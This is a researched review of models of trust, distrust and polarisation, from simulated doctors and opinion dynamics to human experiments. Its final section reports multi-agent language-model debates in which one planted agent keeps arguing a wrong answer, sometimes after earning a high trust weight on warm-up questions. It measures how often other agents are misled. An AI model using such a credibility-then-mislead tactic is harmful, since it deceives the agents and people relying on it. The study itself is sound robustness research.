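O'Connor and Weatherall simulated groups of 2 to 20 doctors, each with 1 to 100 patients a round. The new treatment's success rate ranged from 50.1% to 80%, and m from 0 to 3. They ran each combination 1,000 times, until everyone's credence was above 0.99, everyone's was below 0.5, or the group had polarised. In the ignoring version, a group has polarised when some doctors are above 0.99 and all the rest are at or below 0.5 and ignore the results of those above 0.99.

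Across all the settings in that version, 50% of runs ended in polarisation, 40% in agreement on the truth and 10% in agreement on the wrong answer. These shares mean little, because they depend on which settings the researchers chose, and a single permanent dissenter was enough for a run to count as polarised. The important comparison is with m = 0, where no run polarised. Honest doctors with the same data and the same goal can split permanently even when none of them inverts the evidence.

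Polarisation was more common when m was higher and slightly more common in larger groups, which are more likely to include a strong sceptic. A clearly superior treatment made polarisation less common, but almost every group still split when m was high enough. Higher m also left a larger share of the doctors with the wrong belief.

Milder mistrust delays agreement. With m at 1, groups took two to three times as long to reach consensus as with full trust. *Ignorance in Social Networks* (2023) also found that discounting good evidence delays a correct consensus. *Free Information Disrupts Even Bayesian Crowds* (2026) reports that groups become less accurate when agents hear mostly from others like themselves, even if nobody moves away from an opposing view.

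O'Connor and Weatherall got similar results when they replaced the straight-line formula with curves, so the split does not depend on that formula. It is permanent only if trust reaches 0 at some distance. With a curve that approached 0 without reaching it, polarisation was not permanent, though it could last so long that the difference hardly mattered.

Agreement on a worse option can be more harmful than polarisation. *Learning Whom to Trust* (2026) simulates 400 agents in two communities who learn which sources are credible while choosing between options. The average payoff lost through bad choices was 450 when both communities found the best option, 5,998 when they stayed divided and 11,988 when both settled on a worse one. The scenarios were picked to illustrate each outcome, but the order makes sense because at least some agents in a divided group are right.

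### What inversion adds

Most honest reports favour the new treatment, because it works. With anti-updating, sceptics who are out of reach treat these reports as evidence against the treatment and move towards certainty that it does not work. Polarised groups end with some doctors' beliefs above 0.99 and the rest below 0.01. In the ignoring version, the second sceptic in the table would stay at 0.36. With anti-updating, her belief would fall to 0.35 after the second report and to 0.30 after a third like it.

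Polarisation was slightly more common with anti-updating than with ignoring, and more doctors usually ended up wrong. O'Connor and Weatherall explain that inverted evidence can outweigh the evidence from moderate colleagues. Suppose a doctor at 0.3 hears of three recoveries, one from a colleague at 0.6 and one from each of two colleagues at 0.99, with m at 2 and the same success rates as before. If she ignores the two at 0.99, the moderate colleague's evidence raises her belief to 0.34. If she inverts their evidence, it outweighs the moderate colleague's and she ends below 0.3. In a few settings, mostly with small groups, anti-updating did slightly better than ignoring, but this may have been chance.

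Inversion also makes a split harder to repair. For the Lyme dispute, O'Connor and Weatherall suggest asking a neutral group of researchers to review the evidence, in the hope that both sides will trust people whose beliefs are closer to their own. If m is 2, a sceptic whose belief has stopped at 0.4 would assign a trust value of 0.8 to a neutral reviewer at 0.5, while a sceptic driven to 0.01 by anti-updating would assign the same reviewer only 0.02.

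No doctor in this model has good grounds for inverting a colleague's reports, because every report is accurate and deserves a trust value of 1. The doctors judge reliability by distance in belief, but in this model distance in belief is unrelated to reliability.

### Factions that disagree about everything

Americans who reject climate science also tend to believe that widespread gun ownership poses few risks, although neither belief supports the other. Weatherall and O'Connor (2018), in *Endogenous Epistemic Factionalization*, asked whether distrust alone could tie such beliefs together. Their agents test treatments for two unrelated problems at once and base their trust on both beliefs. The distance d is now the straight-line distance between two points on a square whose sides are the two beliefs:

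d = √((difference on problem 1)² + (difference on problem 2)²)

Suppose two agents both have a belief of 0.5 about problem 2, but hold 0.9 and 0.2 on problem 1, and m is 1.5. They would trust each other completely if trust depended only on their beliefs about problem 2. When it depends on both problems, their beliefs are 0.7 apart and the trust value is -0.05, so their disagreement about problem 1 stops them learning from each other about problem 2.

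The simplest simulations began with a group that had already split on problem 1, half at 0 and half at 1. Agents on opposite sides are then at least 1 apart, so if m is 1 or more, neither side can persuade the other about anything. When such groups also split on problem 2, they tended to split along the same line. Which side ended up with the true belief was random. Weatherall and O'Connor note that because the first belief never changes in these runs, it could equally stand for a political party or any other identity.

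Factions also formed when agents started with random beliefs on two or three problems. Weatherall and O'Connor ran each setting 1,024 times and measured how strongly the final beliefs were correlated, whether positively or negatively. The correlation was stronger than in matching runs where agents judged each problem separately. It was strongest at moderate values of m, because very strong mistrust split the groups into more than two camps. With two problems, there could be one camp for each combination of answers.

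Adding problems made polarisation more likely, since agents can be up to 1.41 apart on two problems and 1.73 on three. This follows from how distance is measured. If agents instead based their trust on the problem on which they agreed most, more problems would give them more chances to agree.

As m rose, fewer agents ended with true beliefs, except that in the runs that began with a split, accuracy rose slightly as m went from 0 to 0.71, the highest value at which everyone still influences everyone else. Weatherall and O'Connor think slower learning probably kept some groups from settling on a wrong answer too early.

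Factions can also form without distrust. Freeborn (2024), in *Rational factionalization for agents with probabilistically related beliefs*, describes ideally rational agents who all receive the same evidence and have no opinions about one another. They agree on how their beliefs are connected and differ only in their starting probabilities. For example, someone may accept or doubt scientific findings on both vaccines and the climate, depending on whether they think scientific institutions are reliable. In this model, whenever beliefs as a whole move apart, they also become correlated. Weatherall and O'Connor claim only that distrust could produce factions when beliefs are not connected in this way, and they accept that shared causes may produce some real factions.

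### Trust values learned from similarity

An earlier model used explicit trust values from -1 to +1 and had no true answers for agents to find. Macy, Kitts and colleagues (2003), in *Polarization in Dynamic Networks*, gave each agent a position of +1 or -1 on several issues. Every pair of agents shares a weight, which starts at random and changes according to how often they agree:

new weight = 0.5 × old weight + 0.5 × average agreement

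Each issue counts as +1 if the two agents agree and -1 if they don't. If a pair with a weight of 0.2 agrees on one issue out of five, their average agreement is (1 - 4) ÷ 5 = -0.6, so the weight becomes 0.1 - 0.3 = -0.2. Each agent then pushes the other towards the opposite of its own position. On each issue, an agent multiplies everyone else's position by the weight they share, adds up the results and, in the simplest version, adopts whichever side has the higher total.

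These rules tend to produce two hostile camps like those in a balanced network with fixed links, but here the links arise from the rules themselves. The triangles in the network tend to become balanced even though no agent knows what any two others think of each other. Consensus is stable if the group starts with it, but Macy and colleagues found that when weights can be negative, a group starting from random positions could not reach it. A large enough disturbance can split a united group, and a divided group is extremely unlikely to reunite.

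Polarisation was most likely when agents judged one another on a single issue. Adding issues at first allowed more than two groups to survive, but with 100 agents and more than about five issues, the population again split into two camps. Three issues give eight possible combinations of positions, so about a dozen agents share each combination and support one another. Ten issues give 1,024 combinations, so most agents start without an exact ally. These agents have less reason to keep their positions, and they join larger coalitions.

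Agents who sometimes wavered when nearly indifferent polarised more than rigid ones, provided the group settled at all. Wavering helped groups escape from stable arrangements of several camps and end up with two. *A Structural Learning Model of Cultural Polarization* offers a similar model, with 100 agents and ten cultural traits, as a possible explanation of why opinions about sex predict opinions about the size of the military.

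Inversion matters more here than in O'Connor and Weatherall's model. Macy and colleagues point out that in earlier models without negative influence, any contact between different groups, however rare, eventually led to uniformity. O'Connor and Weatherall's doctors can stay divided without inversion because their trust falls to exactly 0 and the sceptics stop testing.

In both models, disagreement always reduces trust. *Emergent Discrimination and Polarization in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) presents a more flexible model, in which agents revise their opinions and their distrust of one another together. A message that clashes with an agent's opinion can therefore change the opinion, the distrust or both.

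### The order of the evidence

*Comment on “Endogenous Epistemic Factionalization”*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes an independent attempt to reproduce the factions. The post includes code, which its author had not found in the original paper. In one run, 200 agents considered three problems for 20 rounds, with m set to 2. Some agents found the truth about all three problems, and the others formed clusters that were each wrong about at least one.

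The post's author replaced the formula for q with a simpler rule, in which an agent moves a fraction 1 - dm of the way to the belief that full trust would give, and doesn't move at all if dm is above 1. The author expected the main lesson to stay the same, and in fact nothing changes, because the rule is algebraically identical to the original ignoring version.

A reader of the post objected that the agents are not properly Bayesian, because they reach different conclusions if the same reports arrive in a different order. Suppose a doctor at 0.5 has two colleagues at 0.8, and m is 2. One colleague reports 7 recoveries in 10 patients and the other reports 3 in 10. If the true rate is either 60% or 40%, the two results cancel, so a Bayesian who trusted both would end at 0.5. This doctor ends at 0.38 if she hears the good news first and at 0.42 if she hears the bad news first. Good news brings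 her closer to her colleagues and bad news takes her further away, so the second report gets more weight than the first if it is bad and less if it is good.

The objection is sound and applies to any rule that recalculates trust from the current gap in beliefs. Freeborn's agents avoid the problem because each piece of evidence multiplies their odds by a fixed factor, whatever they currently believe. The doctors in the original model do recalculate trust from that gap, so they are not ideal reasoners who happen to disagree. But people may well judge sources as the doctors do, and the model could still describe them.

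### Is it reasonable to distrust people who disagree?

O'Connor and Weatherall argue that the rule is justifiable, though they do not claim that their doctors are fully rational. They reason that nobody can observe a colleague's reliability directly, and that a scientist's own beliefs are her clearest guide to it. If a paediatrician says that cow's milk contains no nutrition, a parent has good reason to doubt the paediatrician's other claims. Scientists also have to judge sources somehow, and believing known quacks would be irresponsible. On this view, a rule that makes sense for each person can still leave the group worse off.

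According to the LessWrong post, this misidentifies the error. Ignoring people because of their beliefs makes sense only if those people produce misleading evidence, and in the model they don't. The doctors go wrong because their trust does not match their colleagues' trustworthiness.

That criticism seems right about the model. The parent already knows about milk and can use that knowledge to test the paediatrician, but the doctors judge one another by their beliefs about the question they are trying to answer. Those beliefs start out random, so an early disagreement is no evidence of who is reliable. A similar weakness appears in a model by Gentzkow, Wong and Zhang (2024), whose agents judge sources by comparing reports with their own reasoning. Small biases in that reasoning can lead to large differences in whom they trust, even if they all see diverse sources.

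The defence is stronger when some sources do mislead. In 1954, American tobacco companies set up a research committee that selectively shared misleading results about smoking. O'Connor and Weatherall cite a model by Holman and Bruner in which one agent always produces biased results. The other agents did better when they could give less weight to a source whose results looked improbable to them, although some still came to trust the biased agent. Another reader of the LessWrong post suggested that if everyone slants their reports towards what they already believe, distrusting those who disagree might work better than believing everybody.

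A better test would compare each source's data with everyone else's. O'Connor and Weatherall propose distrusting sources whose results persistently differ from most others, and Weatherall again recommends basing mistrust on statistics in the 2025 lecture *Polarization and Factionalization*. An honest doctor with an unpopular belief would pass this test, because her patients recover as often as anyone's. The test works only if most sources are sound, as does Bonald and Combes's method for finding the signs of trust values.

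The LessWrong discussion also produced two remedies that don't eliminate the distrust. One is to cap it, so that even the colleague whose beliefs differ most keeps a little influence and enough evidence eventually persuades everyone. The other is for sceptics to try the new treatment occasionally. A doctor who did so would learn from her own patients, and she would trust those results whatever her colleagues believed.

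## Whether trust and distrust need separate numbers

A trust value of 0 can describe a source that has been right and wrong equally often over many years, or one with no record. *Trust representation under confusion and ignorance* (2018) raises this as an objection to Marsh's scale, which has no suitable value for an agent that someone both trusts and distrusts. Scoring trust and distrust separately, each from 0 to 1, solves the problem. A source with 0.9 for both then differs from one with 0.1 for both, although trust minus distrust is 0 in each case.

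### Net trust and conflict

Kawabe, Koizumi and colleagues (2019), in *Comparing Two-Dimensional Trust Representations*, convert the two scores into another pair of numbers:

net trust = trust - distrust

conflict = trust + distrust - 1

Net trust and conflict both run from -1 to +1. Net trust corresponds to Marsh's single value. Conflict is +1 when the trust and distrust scores are both 1, and -1 when both are 0. If the two scores always add up to 1, conflict is always 0 and the distrust score adds no information, because it is 1 minus the trust score. Kawabe and colleagues argue that Marsh's scale depends on this assumption.

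They illustrate the difference with an imaginary poll in which 100 people in each of three countries say whether they trust their government. "Yes" counts towards trust, "no" towards distrust, "sometimes yes and sometimes no" towards both, and "not interested" towards neither.

| Country | Yes | No | Sometimes each | Not interested | Trust | Distrust | Net trust | Conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
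| X | 20 | 30 | 40 | 10 | 0.6 | 0.7 | -0.1 | 0.3 |
| Y | 30 | 10 | 10 | 50 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | -0.4 |
| Z | 25 | 5 | 50 | 20 | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.2 | 0.3 |

Countries Y and Z have the same net trust, but half the people in Y are not interested and half the people in Z are torn. Countries that differ can also have the same conflict score. In this poll, conflict equals the share of people who are torn minus the share who are not interested, so it would be 0 both in a country with 40 of each and in a country with none of either.

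A single message can also produce conflict. *On Trust Confusional, Trust Ignorant, and Trust Transitions* (Kawabe, Koizumi and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a message that agrees with other messages but comes from an unknown sender.

### Subjective logic

Subjective logic, a system developed by the computer scientist Audun Jøsang, keeps track of how much evidence lies behind an opinion. An opinion consists of a belief, a disbelief and an uncertainty, which add up to 1. If the opinion is about whether a source's next report will be right, and the source has given r right reports and s wrong ones, the usual values are:

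belief = r ÷ (r + s + 2)

disbelief = s ÷ (r + s + 2)

uncertainty = 2 ÷ (r + s + 2)

An opinion also includes a base rate, the probability the agent would assign without any evidence. To get a single probability, the agent multiplies the uncertainty by the base rate and adds the result to the belief. With a base rate of 0.5, this gives (r + 1) ÷ (r + s + 2), the same estimate of reliability as the counting rule used earlier. The trust value then equals belief minus disbelief. A source with 2 right reports and 8 wrong ones has a belief of 0.17, a disbelief of 0.67 and an uncertainty of 0.17, and its trust value is -0.5, as before.

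This system distinguishes mixed evidence from no evidence. A stranger and a source with 100 right reports and 100 wrong ones both have a trust value of 0, but the stranger has an uncertainty of 1 and the source has an uncertainty of 0.01.

Kawabe and colleagues point out that conflict in subjective logic always equals minus the uncertainty, so it can never rise above 0, and trust and distrust cannot both score 0.9. They consider this a flaw because they think too much contradictory evidence can leave an observer confused and unable to judge a source, whereas in subjective logic more evidence always reduces uncertainty.

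They also describe a way around the problem, which is to count each torn person as half a vote for trust and half for distrust. In their poll, this leaves net trust unchanged in all three countries. Uncertainty becomes the share of people who are not interested, 0.5 in Y and 0.2 in Z, so the two countries still differ. Scores that add up to more than 1 may be useful for describing people's feelings, but an agent that checks yes-or-no reports doesn't need them, because each report is either right or wrong. A record of 100 right and 100 wrong is strong evidence that the source is no more reliable than a coin flip.

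### Two tests for influence

Masoumi, Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Regimes of Influence under Trust-Distrust Gating*, built separate scores into a model of opinion dynamics. An agent listens to a neighbour only if its net trust in the neighbour is at or above one threshold and the conflict is at or below another. Its belief then changes continuously:

rate of change = sum, over neighbours who pass both tests, of (belief of neighbour - own belief)

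Every neighbour whose net trust is above the threshold has the same influence, whether that trust is 0.9 or barely above the threshold. Masoumi and colleagues call conflict "uncertainty", which is confusing because uncertainty in subjective logic has the opposite sign.

They name four regimes according to how strict the two thresholds are:

| Regime | Net trust required | Conflict tolerated |
|---|---|---|
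| Accommodating | Low | High |
| Evaluative | High | High |
| Friction-averse | Low | Low |
| Guarded | High | Low |

If enough neighbours pass to keep the network connected, everyone reaches the same belief; otherwise, the group splits into clusters that keep different beliefs. The paper's example of the Guarded regime is close to the boundary between these outcomes.

Masoumi and colleagues simulated networks of 5,000 agents, some with links placed at random, some with a few very well-connected agents, known as hubs, and some with two communities. They repeated each setting 100 times. Starting beliefs ranged from -5 to 5. They drew each trust score at random and calculated distrust from it:

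distrust = 0.5 + ρ × (trust - 0.5) + a small random error

ρ (rho) ranges from -1 to 0. At -1, distrust is roughly 1 minus trust, as it would be if both were measured on a single scale. Near 0, distrust stays close to 0.5 however high or low trust is.

The researchers gave the most positive starting beliefs to the best-connected 5% to 20% of agents (the hubs), which left the rest negative on average. When trust did not depend on how well connected a neighbour was, both the Evaluative and the Friction-averse groups ended near 0. When agents trusted their best-connected neighbours most, Evaluative groups ended on the positive side with the hubs, while Friction-averse groups ended on the negative side.

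This reversal follows from the formula for distrust. With ρ at -0.4 and no random error, a neighbour with a trust score of 0.9 gets a distrust score of 0.34 and a conflict of 0.24, while a neighbour with a trust score of 0.2 gets a distrust score of 0.62 and a conflict of -0.18. Conflict rises with trust, so agents who avoid conflict stop listening to the neighbours they trust most, who in these runs are the hubs. When ρ is close to -1, conflict is near 0 for everyone and the reversal disappears. Masoumi and colleagues acknowledge that their result depends on the relationship between trust and distrust.

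They also tested agents who filtered neighbours by net trust alone. They found no reversal at any of the four thresholds they tried, and concluded that it required the conflict measure. A minimum level of net trust removes the least trusted neighbours first, so it cannot single out trusted hubs. But the random error in distrust is small, so trust nearly determines conflict. A model with a single trust value could exclude much the same neighbours if it had a maximum as well as a minimum.

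### Traders and legislators

The reversal also appeared on a real network of 5,881 users and 35,592 ratings from Bitcoin-OTC, a marketplace whose users rate one another from -10 to 10. Masoumi and colleagues based the trust scores on these ratings but generated distrust with the same formula as before. The test shows that the effect can occur on a network with this shape, but not that real traders trust and distrust the same people.

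A second network, of 3,152 US state legislators and the 107,785 follows between them on Twitter/X, had separate data for trust and distrust. The trust score measured how similar two legislators' positions were in the wider network of followers, and the distrust score measured how far apart their audiences were politically. Both measures are indirect, since nobody asked the legislators whom they trusted. Starting beliefs came from ideology scores, with the sign reversed so that Democrats were positive. The hubs with the most positive beliefs were Democrats, the larger party in the network.

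In the Evaluative regime, the average belief moved towards the hubs as agents placed more trust in well-connected colleagues. In the Friction-averse regime, it stayed on the opposite side from the hubs and barely moved. About 40 groups, many of them single legislators, were not influenced by anyone outside them. Most of their members were less-connected Republicans, who kept the average negative by holding on to their views. But in the simulated networks, all the agents had agreed on a negative belief.

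### How closely distrust mirrors trust

Khanjanianpak and Lin (2026), in *Joint Trust-Distrust Structure Shapes Belief Propagation and Collective Dynamics*, use almost the same model to study when groups agree. They began with 1,000 agents, all linked to one another, and drew trust and distrust independently. When the net-trust threshold was below 0, these agents reached consensus unless the conflict threshold was below about -0.87.

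Khanjanianpak and Lin then made distrust tend to fall as trust rose, using the formula with ρ. Consensus now required a more tolerant conflict threshold in many cases, so it occurred over a smaller range of thresholds. Without random error, the two measures are locked together:

conflict = (1 + ρ) ÷ (1 - ρ) × net trust

This rules out many combinations that independent scores allow, such as high net trust with very low conflict. The table shows the value the conflict threshold must exceed before any neighbour can have influence.

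| ρ | Net-trust threshold of -0.8 | Net-trust threshold of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| -0.4 | -0.30 | 0.21 |
| -0.7 | -0.14 | 0.09 |
| -1 | 0 | 0 |

As trust and distrust get closer to being exact opposites, agents who require little trust have to tolerate more conflict, but agents who require a lot of trust can tolerate less. The highest net trust a neighbour can have also rises, from 0.7 when the correlation ρ is -0.4 to 1 when it is -1. A stronger negative correlation therefore makes agreement harder at some pairs of thresholds but not all. Larger random errors weaken the effect because they scatter neighbours further from the line.

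To reach agreement, agents need some influential neighbours, and the remaining links must also connect the group. Khanjanianpak and Lin calculate a "comfort index", the expected number of neighbours who pass both tests, by multiplying an agent's number of neighbours by the share who pass. If the index is far below 1, most agents listen to nobody and their beliefs hardly change. Agents with about 100 neighbours each reached consensus over a smaller range of thresholds than agents linked to everyone. For a given average number of neighbours, the presence of hubs made little difference to the boundary.

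### Ending opposite to the hubs without inversion

Neither 2026 model inverts a neighbour's belief. A neighbour who fails either test has no influence, like a neighbour with a weight of 0 under DeGroot's rule. A neighbour who passes always attracts the agent's belief, so these models contain neither the opposing rule nor the repelling rule.

When the net-trust threshold is below 0, an agent may therefore move towards a neighbour's belief even though it distrusts that neighbour more than it trusts them. The table shows three neighbours under two pairs of thresholds that Khanjanianpak and Lin used, with ρ at -0.4 and no random error.

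| Trust | Distrust | Net trust | Conflict | Net trust above 0.2, conflict below 0.8 | Net trust above -0.8, conflict below 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.34 | 0.56 | 0.24 | Attracts | No influence |
| 0.6 | 0.46 | 0.14 | 0.06 | No influence | No influence |
| 0.2 | 0.62 | -0.42 | -0.18 | No influence | Attracts |

With the second pair of thresholds, only neighbours the agent distrusts on balance have influence, except for a few slightly trusted ones who get through because of random error. Out of 100 neighbours, about 36 would pass with the first pair and 50 with the second, and nobody would pass with both.

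Khanjanianpak and Lin tried both pairs on networks where the hubs started with beliefs close to +5 and received the most trust. The group ended on the positive side with the first pair and on the negative side with the second. Increasing the number of positive hubs did not change the second result, because the agents were averaging the beliefs of less-connected neighbours, most of whom had started out negative.

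The final beliefs alone could easily suggest that the group had inverted its hubs, but different starting beliefs would show whether it had. If everyone started between 1 and 5, the group in this model would have to end in that range, because averaging cannot take beliefs outside it. Under the opposing rule, even a group whose beliefs all started positive could end at 0.

### What a single number is enough for

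For one yes-or-no report, a listener needs to know only the source's expected reliability. Consider three sources that have been right 0 times out of 2, 2 times out of 10 and 24 times out of 98. By the counting rule, each has an expected reliability of 25% and a trust value of -0.5. If any one of them says yes, the listener's probability of yes should fall from 50% to 25%. The listener has much more evidence about the third source but should treat its report the same way.

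Researchers who score trust and distrust separately may still combine the scores to make a decision. Agata and Kawabe (2025) looked for genuine rescue requests among social media posts from the 2024 Noto Peninsula earthquake in Japan. They gave each message separate scores for trust and distrust, converted these to a single trust value, and accepted the message if that value was above a threshold.

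The amount of evidence starts to matter when the source reports again. Suppose it inspects the same bridge twice, with independent errors, and says both times that the bridge is safe. If the listener started at 50%, the probability that the bridge is safe falls to 10% for the source with 98 past reports, but only to 14% for the source with only two. The source with the short record may be reliable after all, and that possibility matters more after two matching reports than after one.

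Trust should also change more slowly as evidence accumulates. Another right report raises a source's trust value from 0 to 0.2 if the source has been right once and wrong once, but only to 0.005 if it has been right 100 times and wrong 100 times.

Wang, Hang and Singh (2011), in *A Probabilistic Approach for Maintaining Trust Based on Evidence*, measure how certain an agent can be about a source's reliability. They start with a flat curve over all possible reliabilities, which becomes more peaked as evidence accumulates. Certainty is the area between the flat line and the part of the curve that rises above it. It rises with the amount of evidence and, for a given amount, falls as the evidence becomes more evenly split between good and bad. In subjective logic, uncertainty depends only on the amount of evidence, but the split also affects how precisely reliability can be estimated. After 100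 wrong reports, a source's reliability is almost certainly below 5%, while after 50 right and 50 wrong it could easily be anywhere from 40% to 60%.

Wang and colleagues use certainty to decide how much to blame an adviser for a bad recommendation. Suppose two advisers warn an agent against a seller who turns out to be excellent. One bases the warning on a single bad experience and the other on 100. The first warning has a certainty of 0.25, so the agent counts it as a quarter of a mistake and the second as nearly a whole one.

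In *Coping with Inaccurate Reputation Sources* by Teacy, Patel and colleagues (2005), an agent also calculates its confidence, the probability that a source's true reliability is within a chosen distance of the agent's estimate. If this second number is below a set minimum, the agent asks others about their experiences. The table compares the three measures, with the distance for confidence set at 0.1.

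| Right reports | Wrong reports | Trust value | Uncertainty in subjective logic | Certainty (Wang and colleagues) | Confidence (Teacy and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 20% |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.19 | 30% |
| 0 | 2 | -0.5 | 0.5 | 0.38 | 34% |
| 100 | 100 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.82 | Over 99% |

An agent that learns from experience should therefore store a second number, which can be a count of past reports instead of a separate distrust score. A trust value and this count can be converted into belief and disbelief in subjective logic, and vice versa.

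A listener may still want to know why a record is mixed. Masoumi and colleagues mention a news outlet that someone considers reliable on some topics and unreliable on others. If the outlet is right about 90% of local stories and 10% of medical ones, a reader who sees a high conflict score would know that something is wrong, but not which stories to believe. With two trust values, 0.8 for local news and -0.8 for medicine, the reader could accept the local stories and invert the medical ones.

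## Whether people and language models invert distrusted messages

A reader who trusts an outlet at -0.8 on medicine should believe a medical claim less after reading it there. Whether anyone actually responds this way is a separate question. Psychologists and political scientists have looked for this response in people, mostly on political and social issues. Computer scientists have begun to give trust values to groups of language-model agents, and they first had to decide how to apply a number to a paragraph of text.

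### What would count as inversion

Someone has inverted a message only if their belief in its claim falls. If the belief stays the same, they have ignored the message, and if it rises only slightly, they have discounted it. To detect a fall, an experimenter has to measure the belief before and after the message. A comparison group that hears nothing also helps, because people often give slightly different answers when asked the same question twice.

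Experimenters often record whether people move towards or away from the source's position, which tests the repelling rule but can miss the opposing rule. On a scale from 0 to 100 with a neutral point of 50, the opposite of 60 is 40. A person at 70 who inverts a source at 60 should move towards 40, and the first 10 points bring them closer to the source. An experimenter who saw only a small step would count it as agreement.

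### Distrust of climate scientists

In *Rational Irrationality*, Cook and Lewandowsky (2016) studied whether people show contrary updating when they learn that climate scientists agree about global warming. In contrary updating, a person's belief moves in the opposite direction from what the evidence seems to support. They fitted a Bayesian network, a set of linked probabilities, to the participants' answers. They reported that support for free markets strongly influenced both beliefs about the climate and trust in climate scientists. A small number of American conservatives actively distrusted the scientists, and in the fitted model this distrust drove their contrary updating.

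People should lower their belief that humans are warming the climate only if they think scientists are more likely to announce agreement when it is false. Thinking that scientists would announce agreement whatever the truth is not enough, just as a seller who praises every product gives buyers no reason to think a product is bad. If someone at 50% thinks the announcement has a probability of 0.8 if humans are not warming the climate and 0.6 if they are, their belief should fall to 43%.

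A person with those assumptions is reasoning correctly, even if the assumptions are odd. Jern, Chang and Kemp (2014), in *Belief polarization is not always irrational*, also use Bayesian networks to show that people whose beliefs move further apart after they see the same data can be reasoning correctly.

The climate study is the closest match to negative trust in a real controversy, but it concerns a small group whose members were already distrustful before the study. Since distrust went together with support for free markets, it is hard to be sure which of the two caused the result.

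### The search for backfire

Political scientists say a correction backfires when it strengthens the false belief it was meant to remove. Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter looked for this effect in *The Elusive Backfire Effect* (2019). They ran five experiments with more than 10,100 people and tested corrections on 52 issues, including the polarised ones where backfire seemed most likely. They found no correction that backfired. People mostly moved towards the facts, even when the facts were awkward for their own side.

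This is strong evidence that unwelcome information does not usually push people towards the opposite belief. It is weaker evidence about distrusted sources, because a correction can be unwelcome without coming from someone the reader considers a liar. An average shift towards the facts could also hide a few people who moved away from them, as the conservatives in the climate study did.

### Distant and disliked strangers

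Takács, Flache and Mäs (2016), in *Discrepancy and Disliking Do Not Induce Negative Opinion Shifts*, tested more directly whether people shift their opinions away from someone else's. Earlier experiments had mixed several possible causes of such shifts. In some, participants saw an opposing group's opinions along with more extreme opinions from their own group, so those who moved away from their opponents may only have been moving toward their own group.

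In the first of two experiments, 89 sociology students at the University of Groningen gave their opinions on 31 issues, on a scale from 0 to 100. Each student then saw one other person's opinion on one issue and knew nothing else about that person. The student rated how much they would probably like the person, then gave their opinion on the issue again. Each student did this seven to nine times, with a new person and issue each time. The researchers analysed 617 exchanges.

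The further apart two opinions were, the further the student moved towards the other person's opinion. The fitted curve predicts a shift of about 10 points towards someone 50 points away, and about 17 points towards someone 80 points away. Some students moved away, but mainly when the two opinions were already almost the same. A student who starts 2 points from someone has little room to move closer, so almost any change of mind counts as a move away.

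This result is hard to reconcile with models in which distance alone produces distrust. In the model by O'Connor and Weatherall, when mistrust strength is 2, trust reaches zero at a distance of half the scale and turns negative beyond that if agents anti-update. The students still moved towards people at that distance and well beyond it.

In the second experiment, Takács and colleagues manipulated how much participants liked or disliked the other person. Dislike did not make participants move their opinions away from that person's either.

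Neither experiment gave participants a reason to think that the other person was usually wrong. The researchers chose issues with no objectively true answer and deliberately excluded differences in credibility. They found no repulsion from people who are distant or disliked, but they did not test how participants respond to a person with a record of false reports.

In the planet experiment by Schulz and colleagues, participants learned to invert the advice of experts who were usually wrong, but they had only two policies to choose from and received clear feedback after every round.

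Dislike and disagreement alone do not seem to make people invert a source's messages. None of these experiments gave people a source with a known bad record on a question they already cared about, such as vaccines or crime. That would be the best test of whether negative trust occurs in public debates.

### Applying a trust value to text

Under DeGroot's rule, an agent multiplies a neighbour's belief by a trust weight, but a language-model agent receives text, which it cannot multiply by a number. Developers mainly apply trust by stating the trust value in the agent's prompt, using it to choose whose messages the agent receives, or using it to weight the agents' answers in a final vote.

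In *Remember and Reweight*, Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) start from an exact rule that they then have to approximate. In their theory, each message makes one answer more probable relative to another by some factor, and the trust weight is the power to which the agent raises that factor. If the factor is 4, a weight of 1 leaves it at 4, a weight of 0.5 reduces it to 2, and a weight of 0 turns it into 1, so the message has no effect. A weight of -1 would turn it into 1/4, exactly inverting the message, but Jin and colleagues use only positive weights.

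Developers cannot change the probabilities inside a closed model, so they turn the weight into a label. Each agent looks up how often a neighbour's similar answers were right in similar past debates. If this score is above 0.55, the agent sees the neighbour's message labelled as high confidence. If it is below 0.45, the message is labelled as low confidence. Messages with scores in between get no label.

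The cut-off ignores the number of possible answers, although some of the test questions come from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark with up to ten options per question. A neighbour that is right on 40% of those questions would get the low label, and an agent that inverted its messages would lose useful information.

Jin and colleagues had three agents debate for three rounds and compared the full system with a version that had no labels. With three small models, the labels raised average accuracy on four benchmarks by 1.2 to 2.6 percentage points. The labels seem to have helped agents resist a wrong majority. On engineering questions where most agents began with a wrong answer, agents that were right switched to a wrong answer in 41% of steps without labels and 26% with them. On economics questions, such switches were slightly more common with labels, but agents that were wrong corrected their answers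 more than twice as often.

### Whether models follow the numbers

In *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors*, the prompt states each neighbour's trust weight as a number. One version of the system first gives each agent ten warm-up questions with known answers and sets its weight to the square of its accuracy, so an agent that is right 80% of the time gets 0.64. Every later message includes its sender's weight. The prompt tells the receiving agent to rank its neighbours by weight, add up the weights behind each answer and follow the most trusted answer instead of the most popular one.

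The researchers gave each group one agent that kept arguing for a wrong answer. They measured how often the other agents switched from a right answer to a wrong one, on questions that the group got right without this agent. In another version, the bad agent answered the warm-up questions correctly, so it began with a high weight.

| Model | No trust weights | Bad agent has earned a low weight | Bad agent has earned a high weight |
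|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 49% | 21% | 78% |
| Qwen3-235B | 22% | 3% | 61% |
| GPT-5 mini | 19% | 2% | 83% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 9% | 2% | 95% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 10% | 5% | 46% |

The bad agent had the same task during the debates in the last two columns, which differ mainly in the weight attached to its messages. The models evidently used the weights, and GPT-OSS-120B followed them almost completely, but the prompt had told the models to treat the weights as the main factor in their decision. The experiment also doesn't show whether a model gives a neighbour weighted 0.6 twice the influence of one weighted 0.3, as an averaging rule would.

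Freezing the weights caused most of the damage in the last column. When the system kept checking agents on a random fifth of later questions, the figure fell from 61% to 8% for Qwen3-235B and from 95% to 15% for GPT-OSS-120B. Checking without a warm-up helped four of the five models against an agent that was bad from the start, but for MiniMax-M2.5 the figure rose from 10% to 16%.

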